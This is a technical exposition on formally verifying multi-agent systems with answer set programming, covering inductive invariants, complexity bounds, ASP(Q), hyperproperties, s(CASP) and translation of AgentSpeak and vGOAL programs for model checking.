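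The most detailed tests of induction with ASP come from general game playing, where a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it without human help. The rules are a logic program in the Game Description Language (GDL). They define the initial position, each player's legal moves and the position that follows when all players move at once, so they specify a system of several agents acting together. Facts about the game, such as that a cell never holds two pieces, help a program play it. Earlier programs inferred such facts from random sample matches, without proof. Schiffel and Thielscher (2009), in *Automated Theorem Proving for General Game Playing*, proved them by induction.

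Their theorem covers a game description G, a property φ and a set Φ of properties that the system has already proved. If neither the initial-state program nor the step program for φ has an answer set, φ holds in every position the game can reach. The step program assumes both φ and Φ. The proof again considers the first position to violate φ. It also uses GDL's ban on circular definitions through negation, which ensures that a position and a choice of moves determine exactly one answer set of the game rules, so the solver cannot overlook a real violation.

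Noughts and crosses shows why Φ matters. When Schiffel and Thielscher tried to prove that each cell has a single content, the solver returned a counterexample in which both players had the turn and marked the same empty cell, which then contained a nought and a cross. The game never reaches a position in which both players have the turn. After the system proved that exactly one player has the turn and added this fact to Φ, the original proof succeeded.

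They tested 12 games on a 3.16 GHz computer and stopped any proof that used more than 1 GB of memory.

| Property | Games | Proved | Not proved | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one player has the turn | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Each cell has one content | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| The same, assuming that one player has the turn | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| The game is zero-sum | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

"Not proved" means the solver found an answer set, so the property may be false or may need strengthening. Proofs about turns took at most 0.12 seconds, because the rules for taking turns usually depend on little else. Proofs about cells can take much longer, because the rules for the board involve most of the game. The cell proof for a chess-like game called Knightthrough took 51 seconds, and the prover ran out of memory on draughts, Othello and Amazons.

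Haufe, Schiffel and Thielscher (2012), in *Automated Verification of State Sequence Invariants in General Game Playing*, extended the method to properties that compare successive positions, such as "a piece once placed stays in its cell". They also tested many properties in one run. Their program gives each property its own atom instead of requiring a violation, and the solver computes which atoms belong to every answer set. Much of their work went into keeping the ground program small. In draughts, for example, combining every piece with every pair of squares gives 16,384 simple moves, of which only a few hundred are possible.

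In 19 games, the system proved 67 of 134 uniqueness properties, such as "each cell has one content". In the 18 games where the test finished, it proved 1,741 of 8,354 persistence properties, which state that a fact stays true or stays false. These shares understate the method's success, because the totals include every candidate that is true in the initial position, and many of those become false later. In the board game Quarto, where players take turns choosing a piece for the opponent to place, the system proved six of the seven uniqueness properties it tried. The seventh, that exactly one player is choosing a piece, is true at the start but false after the first move.

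The induction failed to prove some true properties. The system proved in 16 of the 19 games that players take turns, and the property was false from the start in two others. It proved in only nine games that every player always has a legal move until the game ends. Quarto is one of the games where this second proof failed. If the board had two empty cells and the only piece left were the one about to be placed, the opponent would have no piece to choose after that move. This cannot happen with sixteen pieces and sixteen cells, but ruling it out requires an invariant that relates the number of remaining pieces to the number of empty cells, and none of the uniqueness properties does that.

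Most proofs took at most a few seconds. The slowest to finish within the 100-second limit took 66 seconds, for persistence in a chess variant. The work on grounding seems to have helped. The system needed 4.8 seconds for the uniqueness properties of an Othello description, a game on which the 2009 prover had run out of memory after a minute.

Games in which a player can get stuck need extra care. Haufe and colleagues describe a game whose only player makes one move and then has none. If one combines the claim that the player always has a move with a property about the next position, the method wrongly accepts the combination. This happens because it evaluates such properties only over sequences with a next position, and the stuck position has no such sequence. They therefore recommend first proving separately that players always have a move. For agents, the same order prevents a deadlock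 from being mistaken for a proof of safety.

*Automated verification of epistemic properties for general game playing* (Haufe and Thielscher, 2012) extends the approach to what players know in games with hidden information.

### Searching until no path of distinct states remains

A bounded search becomes a complete proof once it is long enough, and for a safety property a simple test shows when that is. The shortest run to a violation never visits the same state twice, since one could cut out the detour and get a shorter run. If no run of n steps consists of distinct states, a violation must therefore occur in fewer than n steps or not at all. For the payment agent with its `violated` fluent, these lines restrict the program to runs without repetition:

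```
time(0..n).
diff(S,T) :- time(S), time(T), holds(F,S), -holds(F,T).
:- time(S), time(T), S < T, not diff(S,T), not diff(T,S).
```

The repaired agent has exactly one such run with five steps, "approve, queue, pay, queue, revoke", which visits all six of its reachable states. It has none with six steps. A five-step check is therefore conclusive for runs of any length, and so is the ten-step check in the previous section.

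Liveness properties take more work to prove, because a counterexample is an infinite run that may have to pass through the same state of the agent several times before it closes into a loop. Giordano and colleagues solve this by combining the agent with an automaton for the negated property. The automaton tracks what the rest of the run must still do to count as a counterexample. Its rules split each temporal formula into a condition on the current state and one on the next state. For example, "always p" becomes "p now, and always p from the next state on", and "eventually p" becomes "p now, or eventually p from the next state on".

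A run could satisfy the rule for "eventually p" at every step without p ever becoming true. To rule this out, the automaton divides the conditions that must still come true into two groups. While the run meets the conditions in one group, new ones are added to the other. When the first group is empty, the two swap roles and the automaton marks the state as accepting. A run that passes through infinitely many accepting states meets all its conditions, so it is a real counterexample.

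A combined state consists of the agent's fluents, the current demands and this bookkeeping. The procedure works with paths of such states:

1. Set k to 0.
2. Look for a path of k steps from an initial state whose combined states are all distinct. If there is none, stop: the property holds.
3. Look for such a path from which one more step leads back to an earlier state, with an accepting state somewhere in the loop. If there is one, stop and return it as a counterexample.
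4. Increase k by one and go back to line 2.

The procedure always ends, because finitely many fluents and formulas allow only finitely many combined states. It also never misses a counterexample. Any infinite counterexample visits some accepting state infinitely often, so there is a loop through that state that repeats no other state. There is also a path from the start that repeats no state and ends at the first state it shares with the loop. Together, the path and the loop have the form that the procedure searches for.

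In the mail example from the previous section, the original agent can neglect employee a forever. The counterexample that Giordano and colleagues construct has eight distinct combined states but only two distinct mailbox states (mail for a alone and mail for both), so a search for distinct mailbox states would have stopped far too early. For the agent with the priority rule, the procedure runs out of paths after 15 steps, which proves that mail for a always gets delivered.

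A constraint like the one above compares every pair of states on the path, so the ground program grows with the square of k. In practice, Giordano and colleagues first search for the longest path of distinct states, leaving out the rules about loops, and then use its length as the limit for the counterexample search.

### What the complete search costs

Finding the longest path is often the slowest step. Giordano and colleagues extended the mail agent to serve several mailboxes in a fixed rotation, and could complete the search for at most six mailboxes, which took 162 seconds. They report that the search is feasible only if the specification leaves the agent little freedom.

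A second test used a well-known planning puzzle in which one of several packages contains a bomb. An agent can disarm the bomb by dunking its package in a toilet, but this may clog the toilet until someone flushes it. Giordano and colleagues checked two properties. The first was that once the agent knows package 1 is harmless, it continues to know this. The second was that the agent never dunks package 1 when it knows the toilet is clogged. They compared a specification of the physical facts, a specification of the agent's knowledge, and a version of the knowledge specification that rules out pointless actions such as dunking a harmless package. For the physical specification, they restated both properties without reference to knowledge. Each entry gives the seconds taken to find the longest path, followed by the seconds taken to check the property.

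| Property | Packages | Physical facts | Knowledge | Knowledge, no pointless actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays known harmless | 4 | 262.17 + 103.85 | 15.58 + 6.25 | 0.72 + 0.55 |
| Stays known harmless | 5 | over 1,000 | 366.19 + 30.38 | 4.44 + 1.65 |
| No dunking when clogged | 5 | 134.53 + 134.27 | 13.48 + 3.59 | 0.39 + 0.28 |
| No dunking when clogged | 6 | over 1,000 | 192.80 + 5.78 | 5.43 + 0.57 |

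The physical specification is slow because the solver has to consider every possible location of the bomb and both outcomes of each dunking. Forbidding pointless actions speeds up the proof by removing long paths, but it also changes the agent, so the result applies only to an agent that avoids those actions.

Induction would prove both properties of the knowledge specification in a single step. No action makes the agent forget that a package is harmless, and dunking requires the agent to know that the toilet is not clogged. Neither fact depends on how long the agent can act without returning to an earlier state, but the path search spends most of its time computing that length. The length can be far greater than the number of steps needed to reach any state. For example, an agent that can flip twenty switches, one at a time, can reach any of its states within twenty steps, but it can also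 pass through more than a million distinct states before it repeats one.

However, induction can fail for a true property, as it did for legal moves in Quarto, and return a step that may never happen. A true safety property of a finite system can always be strengthened so that induction proves it, since "the state is reachable" is itself an inductive invariant, but writing that condition down may require listing all reachable states. The induction described here also does not prove that something eventually happens, such as the delivery of a's mail. The path search handles both safety and liveness, needs no invented conditions and returns only real counterexamples, if it finishes.

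An engineer can therefore start with a short bounded search, which finds shallow faults quickly, and then try induction on the safety properties for which the search found no violation. If the step check fails, the engineer may find what to add to the condition by looking at the state where the failing step starts. The complete path search is worth trying for liveness properties, or when the engineer can't think of a way to strengthen the condition and the agent has few choices at each step.

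## Which properties fit the method

The bounded search, the induction check and the path search each use a solver to determine whether a certain kind of run, loop or step exists. Many properties of agents can be checked this way. For example, a single run is enough to refute "The agent acts on a supplier's message only if the bank has confirmed it". Other properties require more than finding one run, loop or step. Proving that an agent can get an invoice paid whatever its bank does requires considering every response the bank could make to each plan, and runs must be compared to prove that an outsider cannot work out a secret.

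### Properties that a single run can refute

Ji classifies the basic questions about an agent by their worst-case difficulty, for finite specifications after grounding. The easiest is whether a given action can lead from one given state to another. This question is in P, which means a computer can answer it in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The computer only has to evaluate each law in the two states and check that the laws cause exactly the values in the second state.

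Deciding whether some run of at most n steps violates a property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Here the evidence is the violating run, which a computer can check step by step. To prove hardness, Ji takes an arbitrary propositional formula φ and describes a module (a component that the agent can load). Loading it can give the variables of φ any values, but a law excludes every state in which φ is false. The agent can therefore load the module if and only if some values make φ true, and deciding whether such values exist is the standard NP-complete problem. Since the construction needs only one step, even deciding whether a given action has any possible outcome is NP-complete.

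Deciding whether every outcome of an action satisfies Q is coNP-complete. For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly, here an outcome in which Q is false. A solver searches for such an outcome, and if there is none, the property holds. To prove hardness, Ji uses the same module with a condition Q that is never true. Every outcome then satisfies Q only if there are no outcomes, which happens exactly when no values make φ true. The construction also shows that an action that can never happen satisfies any requirement on its outcomes.

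Checking a bounded safety property, "no run of at most n steps violates P", is coNP-complete too, because it is the complement of searching for a violation. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly, but there may be no short proof that none exists. These classes describe the worst case, and particular instances can be easy, as DARTES(1) was for Smodels.

The bound n has to be reasonably small for these results, because the evidence lists every state of the run. A bound of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, but a run of that length has a million steps. Helmert's lecture slides *AI Planning* show that a planning task with k true-or-false variables has a plan if and only if it has one of at most 2ᵏ − 1 steps. If n may be that large, the bounded question is as hard as the unbounded one.

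Without a bound on the number of steps, deciding whether an agent can reach a violation is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A search that guesses the run one step at a time only needs to remember the current state, the next one and the number of steps so far. In Ji's setting, m modules and f fluents allow at most $2^m3^f$ configurations, since each module is either loaded or not and each fluent is true, false or absent. The search can stop after that many steps, and by a general theorem, guessing does not take a problem out of PSPACE. The problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE because it includes ordinary planning, which is already PSPACE-complete. Ji's translation of planning uses no modules, so letting an agent load new tools does not raise the worst-case difficulty.

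A small bound is not always enough. Suppose twenty fluents are the digits of a binary counter, all starting at 0. Each digit has an action that changes it from 0 to 1 and resets all lower digits to 0, but the action is possible only when all lower digits are 1. If the violation occurs when every digit is 1, the shortest run that reaches it has 1,048,575 steps, and a bounded search would need a copy of the rules for each step.

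### Plans that must work whatever the environment does

Suppose an agent can pay an invoice by card or by bank transfer, and the bank blocks one of the two. In a plain ASP program, the solver chooses for both sides:

```
1 { use(card); use(transfer) } 1.             % the agent's choice
1 { blocked(card); blocked(transfer) } 1.     % the bank's choice
:- use(X), blocked(X).                        % the payment must go through
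```

The program has two answer sets, and in each of them the bank blocks the payment method that the agent does not use. These answer sets show that the payment can succeed but do not guarantee it. A guarantee requires a choice by the agent that works for every choice by the bank, and no such choice exists here.

ASP with quantifiers, or ASP(Q), can express this difference. Amendola, Ricca and Truszczynski (2019), in *Beyond NP*, introduced the language, in which "there is" and "for every" range over the answer sets of separate programs. If $P_1$ is the first line above, $P_2$ the second and C the constraint, the two questions are

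$$\exists P_1\,\forall P_2 : C \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall P_2\,\exists P_1 : C.$$

The formula on the left is false, because the agent has no single choice that works against every choice of the bank. The formula on the right is true, because an agent that learns which method the bank has blocked can use the other one. An engineer therefore has to specify what the agent knows when it acts. If the agent can react at every step, the formula needs a new pair of quantifiers for each step.

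Each switch between "there is" and "for every" makes the question harder in the worst case, as far as anyone knows. Complexity theorists rank such questions in the polynomial hierarchy, which has NP and coNP on its first level and gains a level with each switch. According to Turner (2002), in *Polynomial-Length Planning Spans the Polynomial Hierarchy*, planning problems with short plans occur at every level. According to Amendola and colleagues, ordinary ASP can express problems up to the second level, while ASP(Q) covers the whole hierarchy.

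Ordinary ASP needs rules with "or" in the head and a technique called saturation to reach the second level. The programmer writes the bank's choice as `blocked(card) ; blocked(transfer).` and adds rules that make both facts true whenever the payment succeeds. An answer set has to be minimal. If the bank has a choice that defeats the plan, that choice yields a smaller set that also satisfies the reduct, so the larger set is not an answer set. The solver's minimality test therefore checks the plan against every choice the bank has. Such programs are hard to write and read, and *An efficient solver for ASP(Q)* (2023) calls ASP less practical for problems beyond NP. Its solver translates ASP(Q) into quantified Boolean formulas, which are propositional formulas with quantifiers over their variables. *Quantifying over Optimum Answer Sets* (2024) adds preferences among answer sets, so that a quantifier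 can range over only the best ones.

A program of this type must not let the environment win by doing something impossible. An impossible action would violate a constraint and leave no answer set, which would count as a failure of the agent's plan. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (He and Thielscher, 2026) prevents this by encoding the opponent's choice as a binary number. The program must carry out the move if the number stands for a legal one. Otherwise the solver may pick any legal move for the opponent, including the one that suits the player best, so the opponent gains nothing from an illegal choice.

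The search for an inductive invariant also has this form, since there must exist a condition that every step preserves. If every true safety property had an inductive invariant expressible as a short formula, unbounded safety would be on the second level of the hierarchy, and so would everything else in PSPACE. Complexity theorists think this very unlikely, so some true safety properties probably have no short inductive invariant.

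### Secrets and what agents know

A safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense is a set of runs, and each run satisfies or violates it independently of the others. Secrecy is different, because whether a run reveals something depends on which other runs look the same. *Deciding Asynchronous Hyperproperties for Recursive Programs* (2022) explains that many security requirements are hyperproperties, which are sets of sets of runs. Some hyperproperties resemble safety properties. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) defines a hyperproperty as "hypersafety" if every violation appears in finitely many finite runs, and neither extending those runs nor adding others can undo it.

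For example, a purchasing agent has a confidential price limit, and its offers should depend only on the supplier's messages. Two runs are enough to refute this. An engineer can put two copies of the specification into one program by giving every time-dependent fact an additional argument, 1 or 2, for the run it belongs to:

```
:- message(M,T,1), not message(M,T,2).    % both runs have
:- message(M,T,2), not message(M,T,1).    % the same messages
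leak :- offer(P,T,1), not offer(P,T,2).   % but different offers
:- not leak.
```

Each answer set describes a pair of runs in which the supplier sends the same messages but receives different offers. If no answer set exists, the limit does not affect the offers within the given number of steps. The check is too strict for an agent that sometimes chooses its offers at random, because its offers could differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the limit.

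Other secrets require quantifiers. Suppose an outsider sees only when the repaired payment agent pays, and wants to know whether the agent has ever revoked an approval. The outsider can be certain that it has only if there is a run with a revocation such that every run with the same payments also contains one. This agent has no such run, because replacing each "revoke" in a run with "approve" gives another possible run with payments at the same steps. The outsider can sometimes be certain that the agent has not revoked an approval. A payment at the third step is possible only after "approve, queue", so the agent has not revoked anything up to then.

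In ASP(Q), the first quantifier would range over runs with a revocation and the second over runs that look the same. Most work on hyperproperties instead uses temporal logics that quantify over runs, such as HyperLTL, and there seems to be no dedicated ASP tool for them. *Quantitative Verification of Opacity Properties in Security Systems* (2022) contrasts these logics with epistemic logic, which has operators for what someone knows.

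Haufe and Thielscher took the epistemic approach when they extended induction to games with hidden information. Haufe's dissertation *Automated Theorem Proving for General Game Playing* (2012) defines two runs as indistinguishable for a player who takes the same actions and receives the same information at every step of both. The player knows φ if φ is true at the end of every run that is indistinguishable from the actual one.

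Haufe's example is a version of noughts and crosses in which the players do not see each other's moves. A player who tries to mark an occupied cell is refused and may try again. Suppose x has marked the top left cell and o has marked the cell next to it. If o tried the top left cell first, o knows where the cross is. Otherwise, the cross could be in any of the other eight cells as far as o knows. The board is the same in both cases, so a player's knowledge depends on the whole run, not just the current state.

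The method can prove statements such as "each player always knows which moves are legal". A similar statement for agents is "the payment agent always knows whether approval still holds". If a manager can revoke approval without telling the agent, two runs that look the same to the agent refute this statement, because approval holds in only one of them. The method cannot prove that a player does *not* know something, because Haufe excludes such statements in order to reason about individual runs. To refute "the supplier does not know the limit", one would have to show that the limit is the same in every run the supplier considers possible, which cannot be done with a fixed number of runs. An engineer can therefore use the method to prove that an agent has the information it needs, but not that information stays secret from an agent.

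Haufe shows that if a fact about the game holds in every reachable state, every player always knows it and knows that the others know it, because players consider only runs that the rules allow. An ordinary safety proof therefore also establishes this knowledge, without a separate proof, provided that all the agents know the specification.

Other ASP systems handle richer forms of knowledge. *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (Burigana, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) presents PLATO, a planner that reasons about agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs and performs competitively on benchmarks from the literature. Thielscher's *GDL-III* adds a single keyword to the game language so that a game's rules can depend on what players know, and gives an answer set program for reasoning about such games. Epistemic logic programs have rules that can refer to what is true in all answer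 sets. *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) surveys these programs, and *Solving Epistemic Logic Programs using Generate-and-Test with Propagation* (2024) describes a solver for them.

### Probabilities

Answer sets have no probabilities, so a plain solver can show whether a payment is possible but not how likely it is. Counting answer sets does not give the probability either. Only one of the payment agent's eight three-step runs contains a payment. In that run, the agent has one possible action at the first step, three at the second and four at the third, so if it picks at random each time, the run's probability is 1/12, not 1/8.

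He and Thielscher add a third quantifier to ASP, for chance. Their programs compute the highest probability with which a player can win within n steps against an opponent who always tries to lower it. If the game has ended in state S, this probability P(S,n) is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. If the game has not ended and n = 0, it is 0. In all other cases,

$$P(S,n)=\max_{a}\ \min_{b}\ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}P(S_{abr},\,n-1),$$

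where a and b are the moves of the player and the opponent, R is the set of chance events possible in S, and $S_{abr}$ is the next state. In their smallest example, the player moves left or right and chance then selects one of three events. Moving left wins with two of the events and moving right wins with the third, so the answer is 2/3.

The number of possible chance events can change from state to state, and the program has to make them equally likely each time. He and Thielscher do this with a series of weighted coins. With three possible events, the first coin selects the third event with probability 1/3. Otherwise, a fair coin decides between the other two, so each of them also has probability 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3.

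The researchers solve a program by translating it into a propositional formula with the same three quantifiers and passing this to an existing solver. On small random variants of noughts and crosses, Connect-4 and Nim, the approach was competitive with an ordinary forward search through the game. An engineer could use it to check safety by treating a violation as a win, which would give the worst-case probability of a violation. However, the engineer would have to supply the probabilities, and for many agents nobody knows them. For larger systems, engineers usually turn to probabilistic model checkers, which researchers have also applied to agent programs. *Quantitative Verification of Opacity Properties in Security Systems* uses probabilistic model checking for secrecy, with a logic called OpacPTL.

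### Continuous time and quantities

Becker and colleagues' difference constraints keep clock times out of the ground program, but some agents also control quantities that change continuously. Suppose an agent fills an empty tank at two litres a minute for three and a half minutes and then drains it at the same rate. The tank must never hold more than 6.5 litres. It holds six litres after three minutes and six again after four, so a specification that records the level once a minute misses the seven-litre peak in between. Shorter intervals would reveal the peak, but they make the ground program larger, and no fixed interval is short enough to catch every fault.

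s(CASP) avoids grounding. It starts from a query, such as whether the level can exceed 6.5 litres, and works backwards through the rules, as Prolog does. Time can remain a constrained variable, so the answer for the tank would be the whole period between 3.25 and 3.75 minutes. *Early Validation of High-level Requirements on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives this ability to reason about continuous time and change as the main reason for choosing s(CASP). The system returns a partial answer set containing only what is needed to answer the query.

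s(CASP) can also look for assumptions under which a query succeeds, using pairs of rules like `p :- not q.` and `q :- not p.`, which leave open whether p is true. If p means that a sensor has failed, s(CASP) can work out that the level becomes too high in that case, although the program doesn't include the failure as a fact.

Researchers have used s(CASP) to check requirements for physical systems before anyone builds the systems. They write the requirements in the event calculus, where events happen at points in time and make fluents true or false. A fluent can also carry a quantity that follows a given trajectory between events. *Early Validation of High-level Requirements on Cyber-Physical Systems* argues that such a model stays close to the wording of the requirements, which leaves less room for translation errors.

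Hall, Varanasi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning of Model-Augmented System Requirements*, illustrated the approach with an altitude alerting system for aircraft. They checked whether the requirements were consistent and could withstand failures. They also added general knowledge about such systems to the model to find situations that the requirements did not cover.

In *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus and Answer Set Programming*, Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024) translated an existing requirements document for a PCA pump, a medical device that lets patients give themselves doses of a painkiller. Their analysis automatically found subtle violations of critical safety properties. These are faults in the requirements, and a pump has them only if its makers followed the document exactly. Vašíček and colleagues want to find such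 faults early because correcting a requirement is much cheaper than correcting a finished device.

Without grounding, the search may never end, because a query about unlimited time can lead to an endless chain of further queries. If a query does not finish, the engineer has neither a counterexample nor a proof. Vašíček and colleagues report that s(CASP) still has limitations in evaluating such models, and propose improvements.

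### Choosing a query

| Property | Suitable query | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|
| No run of at most n steps violates P | One ASP search for a violating run | Longer runs may violate P |
| Every outcome of an action satisfies Q | One ASP search for an outcome without Q | Also holds if the action has no outcome |
| No run of any length violates P | Induction, or a search until no path of distinct states remains | The invariant may be hard to find, or the path search too slow |
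| Something good eventually happens | A search for a looping run | Often needs a fairness assumption |
| A plan works whatever the environment does | ASP(Q), or saturation for a single switch of quantifiers | Becomes harder with each reaction the agent can make |
| An agent always knows a fact | Induction with knowledge operators | Cannot prove that an agent does not know something |
| A secret has no influence on what outsiders see | Two copies of the specification in one program | Random choices by the agent cause false alarms |
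| An outsider can never infer a secret | ASP(Q): a run such that all runs that look the same share the secret | Covers a fixed number of steps |
| A violation has at most a given probability | ASP with chance quantifiers, or a probabilistic model checker | Needs known probabilities, and the ASP tests covered only small games |
| A continuous quantity stays within its limits | An s(CASP) query on an event calculus model | The search may not end |

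## Checking agent programs by translation

So far, the payment agent has been a specification written for use in proofs. Many engineers instead write agents in an agent programming language, and an interpreter executes the program directly. To check such a program with an ASP solver, one must first translate it into rules. The agent still runs in its original language, so a proof about the translation applies to the program only if the two behave alike.

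### Beliefs, goals and plans

AgentSpeak is one of these languages. It follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, explain that a BDI agent has beliefs about itself and its surroundings, desires (its long-term goals) and intentions, which are the goals it is pursuing at the moment. The programmer supplies plans. Here is one for paying an invoice:

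```
+!settle(I) : approved(I) <- log(I); pay(I).
```

The trigger, before the colon, is a new goal to settle invoice I. The context, between the colon and the arrow, is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body, after the arrow, lists what to do.

At the start of each cycle, the agent takes in what it perceives and any messages, and updates its beliefs. Each change of belief or new goal is an event. The agent picks an event, collects the plans whose trigger matches it, keeps those whose context follows from its beliefs, and commits to one, which becomes an intention. It then carries out one step of one intention and begins the next cycle. A step can be an action, a new goal, a change of belief or a message to another agent. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) gives precise rules for such messages.

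The agent tests the context only when it commits to the plan. If a manager withdraws approval after that, the agent drops the belief `approved(I)` but continues with the body and pays. The plan therefore has the same fault that the four-step search found in the original payment specification, even though it checks for approval.

### From program to net to answer sets

TU Clausthal's *Model Checking With Logic Based Petri Nets* summarises how Tristan Behrens and Jürgen Dix check AgentSpeak programs in two stages. They turn the program into a "simple logic Petri net" and then turn the net into a logic program with default negation. Simple logic Petri nets work with logical expressions instead of the plain tokens that move from place to place in the nets Heljanko and Niemelä used. The labels on their arcs give the conditions before and after each transition, according to APICe, a research site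 at the University of Bologna.

The program below is a simplified illustration of the idea, using the plan above and a single invoice. It is not Behrens and Dix's own encoding. `next(log)` means the agent has an intention whose next step is to log the invoice.

```
#const n = 4.
time(0..n).  step(0..n-1).

trans(adopt).   needs(adopt,goal).       needs(adopt,approved).
                removes(adopt,goal).     adds(adopt,next(log)).
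trans(log).     needs(log,next(log)).
                removes(log,next(log)).  adds(log,next(pay)).
trans(pay).     needs(pay,next(pay)).
                removes(pay,next(pay)).  adds(pay,paid).
trans(revoke).  needs(revoke,approved).  removes(revoke,approved).

holds(goal,0).  holds(approved,0).

1 { fires(X,T) : trans(X) } 1 :- step(T).
:- fires(X,T), needs(X,A), not holds(A,T).

holds(A,T+1) :- fires(X,T), adds(X,A).
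holds(A,T+1) :- holds(A,T), step(T), not removed(A,T).
removed(A,T) :- fires(X,T), removes(X,A).
```

"Adopt" is the agent's commitment to the plan, "log" and "pay" are the steps of the body, and "revoke" is the manager's message. `approved` represents the agent's belief, which may differ from what the manager has decided.

Behrens and Dix prove that the answer sets of the logic program describe the interleaved executions of the net, and that their nets correctly model AgentSpeak agents and systems of several such agents. Together, these results allow any ASP solver to check an AgentSpeak program. In Ji's corresponding theorem for agent harnesses, the sequence of actions is fixed beforehand, and the answer sets are exactly the executions with that sequence. Ji's version therefore suits replaying a known sequence, whereas Behrens and Dix let the solver choose the transitions.

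"Interleaved" means that transitions happen one at a time, in every order the net allows. If three agents each have one independent step to take, there are six possible orders; with ten agents, there are over 3.6 million. Heljanko and Niemelä's encoding allows several transitions in one step, which avoids most of these orders without changing which states of their nets are reachable.

Petri nets encoded in ASP also have uses outside verification. *Encoding Petri Nets in Answer Set Programming for Simulation Based Reasoning* (2013) explores all the ways a net's state can evolve, in order to answer questions about biological pathways.

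### What a missing answer set means

According to TU Clausthal, the absence of an answer set indicates a deadlock. In a proof by refutation, the absence of an answer set is the result the engineer hopes for. The difference lies in what the program requires. Behrens and Dix's program describes executions and nothing else, so if it has no answer set, there is no execution of the required length. A refutation program also requires a violation. To see how easily one can confuse the two, add the usual lines to the invoice program:

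```
violation :- fires(pay,T), not holds(approved,T).
:- not violation.
```

| Steps n | Answer sets without these lines | Answer sets with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The fault appears only at n = 4, in the runs "adopt, log, revoke, pay" and "adopt, revoke, log, pay". The zeros in the last column for n = 1, 2 and 3 show that no run of those lengths has the fault. The zero for n = 5 is not evidence of safety, because no run has five steps, as the zero in the middle column shows. An engineer who checked only n = 5, thinking that a larger bound is a stricter test, would pass a faulty agent. Checking n = 1 to 4 separately covers every run.

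The middle column can also hide a deadlock. If the manager revokes approval before the agent adopts the plan, the agent can do nothing more and never settles the invoice. The program still has answer sets for n = 2, 3 and 4, because other runs continue. To find a deadlock in a single run, one has to ask for it:

```
blocked(X,T) :- needs(X,A), time(T), not holds(A,T).
:- trans(X), not blocked(X,n).
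```

Now an answer set is a run that ends in a state where every transition is blocked. For n = 1 the solver returns "revoke", which leaves the goal unmet. For n = 4 it returns all three runs, but in each the agent has finished. A deadlock check must distinguish being stuck from having finished, for instance by also requiring that `paid` is false at the end. In Heljanko and Niemelä's tests, too, an answer set represented a deadlock.

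Adding the line `needs(pay,approved).` removes the violation. This line corresponds to a payment action that itself rejects unapproved invoices. A separate test of approval between "log" and "pay" would not be enough, because the manager could revoke approval after the test but before the payment.

### GOAL and vGOAL

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues automatically translate AgentSpeak programs into Promela or Java, then check the result with an existing model checker, SPIN for Promela or Java PathFinder for Java. Each translation needs its own argument that it is faithful to the original program. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) raises the same concern about a method that translates several agent languages into a common one, and adds that approaches built for AgentSpeak take a lot of work to extend to other languages.

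With the agent language GOAL, the interpreter can do much of the translation. A GOAL agent has no ready-made plans and derives its next action from its beliefs, goals and rules. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (Yang and Holvoet, 2022) labels each state of the agent with a minimal model, the smallest set of facts that satisfies its beliefs and general knowledge. For example, if the agent believes that an invoice is approved and funded, and its general knowledge includes the rule that such invoices are payable, the minimal model also contains the fact that the invoice is payable. The definition of an answer set also uses a smallest set. However, an ASP solver generates a whole run as one model, whereas here each model covers one state and a separate procedure links the states.

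*Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) centers on a translator for programs in vGOAL, an extension of GOAL for specifying safe decisions. The translator starts with the initial beliefs and goals of all agents and computes every decision each agent could make, using the same decision procedure as the vGOAL interpreter. It combines the agents' decisions in all possible ways, records the resulting states and continues from those. A state is final when no agent has a goal left. The result is a transition system, a complete list of states and the steps between them, which the translator writes out for the model checker NuSMV.

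Yang and Holvoet prove that the transition system and the vGOAL specification are bisimilar. Each can match every step of the other and reach a state with the same label, so any property that the checker can express holds for both or for neither. The proof depends on both using the same decision procedure. This keeps the translation close to the program, but an error in the procedure would affect both.

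For probabilistic questions, the translator adds each action's probability of success to the model, then passes it to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. If an agent has several possible decisions in a state, the translator scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. This treats the agent as choosing at random, which may be wrong for an agent with a fixed preference.

### Three robots in a warehouse

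The case study is a real logistics system in which three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station. The robots compete for locations, and a fourth agent grants permission to enter them. Picking, dropping, charging and moving can all fail. The safety requirements are that a robot keeps its battery at a safe level and stays in safe locations. The specification printed in the paper lists these requirements for only two robots. That may be an abbreviation, but a checker given this exact text would accept an unsafe third robot.

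Besides safety, Yang and Holvoet checked that the robots can achieve all their goals without an error. They wrote this for NuSMV and Storm respectively as

$$EG(ok \rightarrow EF\,done) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{>0}[\,ok\ U\ (ok\wedge done)\,].$$

EG means "on some path, always", EF means "on some path, eventually", and U means "until". The NuSMV and Storm formulas can differ in truth value. If the only route to the goal passes through an error, the NuSMV formula is true and the Storm formula is false. Yang and Holvoet treat the two as equivalent, and they had the same truth value in the paper's tests.

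The times below are in seconds, on a 2020 laptop.

| Deliveries per robot | States | Generating the model | Checking in NuSMV | Checking in Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all from the same station | 1,799 | 90 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| 2, all from the same station | 8,484 | 1,067 | 27.9 | 61.7 |
| 2, from both stations | 22,572 | 6,320 | 224.8 | 348.5 |
| 3, from both stations | 45,743 | 25,023 | 1,461.5 | 2,153.3 |

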